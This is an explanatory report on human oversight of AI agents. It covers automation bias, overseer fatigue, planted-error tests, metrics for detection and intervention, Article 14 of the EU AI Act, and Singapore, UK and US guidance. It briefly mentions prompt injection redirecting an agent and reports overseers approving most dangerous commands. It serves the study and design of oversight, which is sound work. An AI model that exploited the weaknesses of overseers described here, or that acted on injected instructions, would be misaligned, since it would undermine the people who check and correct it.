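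This would save attention, but it runs into Bainbridge's problem, which is that people who make fewer decisions bring less practice and context to each one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training. A finance manager who sees only one unusual payment a month will need more explanation for it than one who handles payments every day.

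In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) rejects human oversight of systems that advise on decisions. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the system's advice just when they most need it. He concludes that they should commit in advance to following it.

One trial that Sánchez reviews gives this view some support. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the goal is to diagnose a written case correctly, a physician's changes may well make the model's answer worse.

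A user's precommitment to defer to the agent is harder to justify when the user has information that the system lacks. For example, no model can predict with certainty whether a traveller would rather miss a dinner or a flight. Precommitting to defer also offers no protection if a prompt injection has redirected the agent. The decisions to reserve for people are therefore those that depend on their wishes or authority, along with irreversible actions for which they can get better information than the agent has. Reserving the most difficult decisions instead could leave people with the ones they are worst at making.

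### What might keep overseers capable

**Deliberate pauses.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own answer before they see the agent's. A traveller might enter the conference dates, and the software would compare them with the booking. This should make people less likely to defer to the agent, but it works only when they can form their own view. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove the pauses.

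**Interfaces that restore context.** Before asking for a decision, an agent could show what has changed since the user last looked, what it has tried and what remains uncertain. The evidence for such displays is mixed. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors. The fly graph suggests it is better to show a fact that would look different if the work were wrong. Bainbridge likewise wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late.

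**Breaks and rotation.** The half-hour limit on attention is a good reason to divide long periods of monitoring among several people. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but they don't test these on people who oversee agents. With rotation, each new overseer also has to rebuild a picture of the work. A handover period, like the one Bainbridge's operators gave themselves, would make this easier.

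**Practice without the agent.** Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A programmer could write or debug some code each week without an agent. But the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy studies were still doing some examinations without AI, so if their skill really fell, that amount of practice wasn't enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results are consistent with skill recovering over a longer period without AI, but that study didn't test the effect of practice.

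**Training.** Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching people to recognise typical errors and notice when their attention is slipping. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received no wrong ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't fully protect physicians from the effect of wrong suggestions.

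An employer can plant known mistakes in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer misses several, the employer can offer a break or more training. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that this can reveal failures that approval rates don't reveal, but it doesn't show that planting errors makes people more alert.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. In one study Bainbridge cites, people with computer assistance did worse because they made every decision themselves anyway and also had to check the computer. Employers should therefore plant errors sparingly and tell people afterwards which errors were planted. They also need to make sure that a planted action can't take effect, even if someone approves it.

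These remedies will do little to help an overseer whose manager rewards only speed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage careful review and choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the work.

### How to measure oversight

Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Designers can test whether people have control by creating faults in a safe copy of the system and observing what happens.

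| Quality | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of faulty actions caught, and share of sound ones stopped | Someone who stops everything catches every fault |
| Intervention | Share of responses that fix the problem | Stopping a run may leave a task half-finished |
| Time | Delay between the fault and the response | A quick approval may show skill or neglect |
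| Workload | Hours spent and mental effort reported | Low effort may mean that the person has stopped checking |
| Recovery | Share of the damage repaired, and how long that took | Test faults may be easier to repair than real ones |

These qualities depend on each other. Suppose travellers notice 80% of wrong bookings, choose the right response in 75% of those cases, and do so before the refund deadline in half of the cases that remain. The share of wrong bookings that they put right is:

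0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30

Perfect detection would raise this share only to 37.5%. If the designers instead got 90% of the correct responses to come in time, perhaps by choosing rooms with later deadlines, the share would rise to 54%. Testing only detection would have led them to pursue the smaller improvement.

It also takes many tests to judge one person. Someone who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%, but at one planted error per 200 approvals, 100 tests would take 20,000 approvals. Employers can get useful results sooner by combining a team's figures, which also reduces the temptation to punish an individual for a few misses.

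Everyday records can add to these tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or for people who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Either could indicate declining attention, though a reviewer may also get faster by learning the job. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. People may also start working to improve the numbers, for example by waiting before they click if they know that the software times each approval.

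Designers should also compare how well the agent and the person do separately and together. If the GPT-4 trial had measured only the physicians who had the model, it would not have shown how much better the model did alone. For agents, this comparison would show which decisions people improve and which they only delay.

Zhu and Cai would let an agent do more only where there is evidence that people or software can detect its failures and recover from them safely. A company could apply this to the hotel assistant by raising its spending limit only after travellers had caught, say, nine in ten planted booking errors in time to cancel. If that share fell in later tests, the company would lower the limit again.

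## What do laws and standards require of the design?

From 2 December 2027, EU law will require companies to design certain high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The rule depends on what a system is for, so it will cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the hotel assistant. Regulators in Singapore and the UK have published guidance on agents, and the US is working on standards, but most of this is voluntary. Critics doubt that requiring human oversight protects anyone when overseers miss so many errors.

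### The duty in Article 14

The EU's AI Act makes the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, responsible for designing for human oversight. *Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

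Suppose an employer uses an agent that reads job applications, scores them, sends rejections and books interviews. The left column of this table lists what the agent's overseers must be able to do under Article 14. The other columns give possible ways to meet or miss each requirement.

| Ability | A feature that would help | A feature that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | A short list of tested weaknesses, such as lower accuracy on Portuguese CVs | A 60-page manual |
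| Notice anomalies | An alert when the rejection rate jumps from 60% to 90% | A live log that scrolls too fast to read |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recruiters rate some applications before they see the agent's score | A permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes |
| Interpret the output correctly | Each score links to the lines of the CV that support it | "72/100" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejections wait a day, and recruiters can change them | A button that corrects the score after the rejection has gone out |
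| Intervene or stop the system | A control outside the model ends the run and cancels unsent emails | Typing "stop" into the conversation |

Most of these abilities correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. Article 14 covers alertness less fully and doesn't address the overseer's intentions.

Some of the wording is better suited to advisory systems than to agents. A recruiter can reverse an applicant's score, but not a rejection that an agent has sent and the applicant has read. The ability to reverse an agent's output is therefore of little use unless the provider delays irreversible actions or requires approval for them.

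The stop control must also bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For an industrial robot, that might mean standing still. If the recruitment agent has sent half of its emails, stopping at once could leave two people invited to the same interview slot. The harness therefore needs a record of unfinished work. The stop control must also stop any helper agents.

The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is weak because overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Even a well-designed screen may not help recruiters who have to make 200 decisions an hour. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no limit on their workload.

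Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration and border uses. If each checker independently accepted 30% of false matches, both would accept only 9%. The reduction would be smaller if the same misleading image or score influenced both checkers.

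For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The oversight measures must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a provider may not be able to blame the employer if recruiters approve everything by reflex. Reflexive approval is easy to foresee, since Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Courts have not yet decided whether this argument works.

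### Which agents are covered

The Act classifies a system as high-risk in two main ways. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. The Act makes exceptions for systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

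An agent that decides who gets a personal loan is therefore high-risk, while one that pays a company's invoices usually isn't, even if it could lose more money. The hotel assistant is on neither list, although it can spend someone's savings and read their email. This is a gap for agents, because the Act sorts systems mainly by purpose and, as Zhu and Cai argue, the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its access and tools.

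General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the same product can book hotels and rank job applicants. Classification under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intends, as shown in its instructions and marketing. Under Article 25, an employer that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the design duties.

That employer may be unable to carry out those duties. It can write instructions and restrict access, but it probably can't change the model or add a stop control to someone else's harness. The original supplier would normally have to help by providing information and technical access, but it does not have to if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer to meet those duties without the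 supplier's help.

### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a delay of 12 months. Companies that break the rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

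One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and they missed the original 2025 deadline. One of their drafts covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows a standard complies with the requirements that standard covers, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

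Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not define the word, so the standard on oversight could greatly affect what providers build. It could require tests with planted errors, or it could accept a manual and a stop button.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of both high-risk and non-high-risk uses. Examples involving general-purpose agents would be particularly useful because Article 14 doesn't mention agents.

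### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published the most detailed general guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed safeguards for agents in finance. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published examples of good and poor practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage.

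| Text | Who is bound | What they must build | What is only advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The means for people to understand, override and stop the system | Nothing, but providers choose the features |
| Singapore, general framework | Nobody | Nothing | Checkpoints, limited access, audits of oversight |
| Singapore, finance safeguards | Nobody | Nothing | Checks before each action, human review, records |
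| UK, FCA good practice | Nobody directly, but existing rules bind regulated firms | Controls good enough to meet the existing rules | Trained overseers, escalation routes, testing before launch |
| US, agent standards | Nobody | Nothing | Standards still in development |

#### Singapore

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the general framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

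The first version, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and at limits that users set for themselves. For example, a delivery agent might have to ask for approval if it picks a route twice as long as the median. The framework also recommends that each agent have its own identity and that users not be able to give it permissions they don't have themselves.

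The January version also advises designers to keep approval requests short and clear instead of showing people long logs. This is sensible as long as the request still shows what the action will do, which was the deciding factor in the tests of Caper.

IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. It also distinguishes controls that software enforces from those that exist only in a prompt. It warns that a loss of staff skills could threaten a business's ability to keep running. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

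MAS and a group of financial and technology companies wrote the MAS paper in response to the same difficulty, that agents can act too fast for people to intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). Their framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each proposed action before it happens, and what records the institution keeps. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, placing trades or approving credit.

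Suppose a bank lets an agent pay suppliers up to S$5,000. Software could let through a S$4,800 invoice from a regular supplier but send the same invoice to a person if the account number had changed. The bank would keep a record of the rule, the decision and whoever made it. People would make fewer decisions than if they had to approve every payment, but someone would still have to foresee that a changed account number is suspicious.

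Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't indicate what MAS will expect of banks. So a bank doesn't break any rule by ignoring it.

#### The United Kingdom

The FCA's position is different because it already regulates the firms it is advising. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples from its supervision and testing work. The publication created no new rules, but firms must still follow existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. Ignoring an example is therefore not an offence, but the resulting harm to customers may be evidence that the firm broke a binding rule.

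According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. Staff had no clear way to escalate problems, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. This supports treating oversight as a design requirement, although the FCA's examples don't measure how much early planning helps.

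Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) expects the regulator to demand more as AI systems gain autonomy. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, described in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Those firms don't represent the whole British financial sector.

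The FCA added more specific expectations in November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that regulated firms and their senior managers stay responsible even when another company supplies the agent. They should be able to show that they understand the agent's autonomy, its risks and the real-time controls on those risks. Firms should also work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what the customer has allowed it to do.

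The hotel assistant's supplier can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology company if the assistant provides a regulated service. Payment services are on the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation, so the supplier is more likely to need it if the assistant moves money from the traveller's bank account than if it only compares hotels.

The FCA also plans a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. It says firms' duty to report major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Designers would then have to make the software keep a usable record of blocked payments, because a near miss may not cause a loss that anyone would notice.

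#### The United States

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched the US initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity by 2 April.

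This work could make it easier to tell whose agent is acting and with what permission, which an overseer needs to know, but it has less to do with whether the overseer can judge the agent's work. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but Pillsbury (2026) suggests that they could later influence procurement requirements and what financial supervisors do. A software company might then have to meet them to win a contract even though no law requires it.

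### Green's case against oversight mandates

All these texts are based on the assumption that human oversight can make AI safer. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

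Green argues first that people can't do what these policies require. They often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. His evidence came mainly from software that advises people, but the experiments with agents had similar results, with overseers approving most of the dangerous commands and accepting many wrong answers.

Second, he argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency can say that an official makes the final decision, it has less need to show that the software works. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official.

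In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, partly because its maker kept the method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings. This safeguard depended on judges giving the right weight to a score when they couldn't inspect how it was calculated.

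Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that software is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it. Without evidence that officials catch the software's errors, the agency couldn't rely on those officials as a safeguard.

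The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the necessary oversight measures in their technical documentation, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators grounds to ask for evidence that oversight works. But for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, providers check their own compliance, and no outsider has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

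Green's proposal also has drawbacks. Testing oversight takes time, and a useful system may be unavailable while its supplier collects evidence. The current way of making decisions may be worse than the new one, so delay isn't always the safe choice. Public approval makes sense for software that decides who gets welfare benefits, but would be excessive for a hotel assistant.

### What oversight is worth when people miss errors

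Human oversight can still be valuable when overseers catch few errors, because it also provides accountability. If a named manager has to answer for an agent's decisions, the company can't dismiss a wrongful rejection as the computer's mistake, and it has a reason to fix the cause. For this to be fair, the person responsible must have the power to change the system. The FCA's focus on senior managers is therefore fairer than a policy of blaming whoever clicked "approve".

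Oversight also lets people contest decisions, and reviewing complaints is easier than checking everything an agent does. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 1,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. Twelve of those 20 complain, along with 18 applicants who were rightly rejected. A reviewer then has 30 cases to read instead of 1,000, and 40% of those cases contain an error, compared with 2% of all the rejections. Applicants can also point to qualifications that the agent overlooked.

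This would still leave eight wrongly rejected applicants without a remedy. People can't complain about decisions they don't know about, and those with the least time or confidence may be the least likely to try. A right to contest decisions therefore doesn't excuse a high error rate.

The power to stop an agent is useful even if its overseer never detects a fault. If a faulty update makes an employer's agent wrongly reject 50 people a day and a newspaper reports the problem on the third day, stopping the agent then limits the wrongful rejections to 150. There would be about 1,500 if the employer needed a month to disconnect it.

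These are good reasons to require accountable managers, a route for complaints and a working stop control, whether or not reviewers are good at spotting errors. They don't answer Green's objection to systems that would be too dangerous without a reviewer. The provider of such a system is claiming that the reviewer will catch enough errors, and should have to prove that claim.

Before launch, the recruitment agent's provider could test the recruiters' review by adding 20 wrongful rejections to a realistic set of applications. If recruiters caught only three, their review shouldn't count as a safeguard, and the provider would have to improve the agent or remove its power to reject people. Applicants should be able to ask for a human review in either case.
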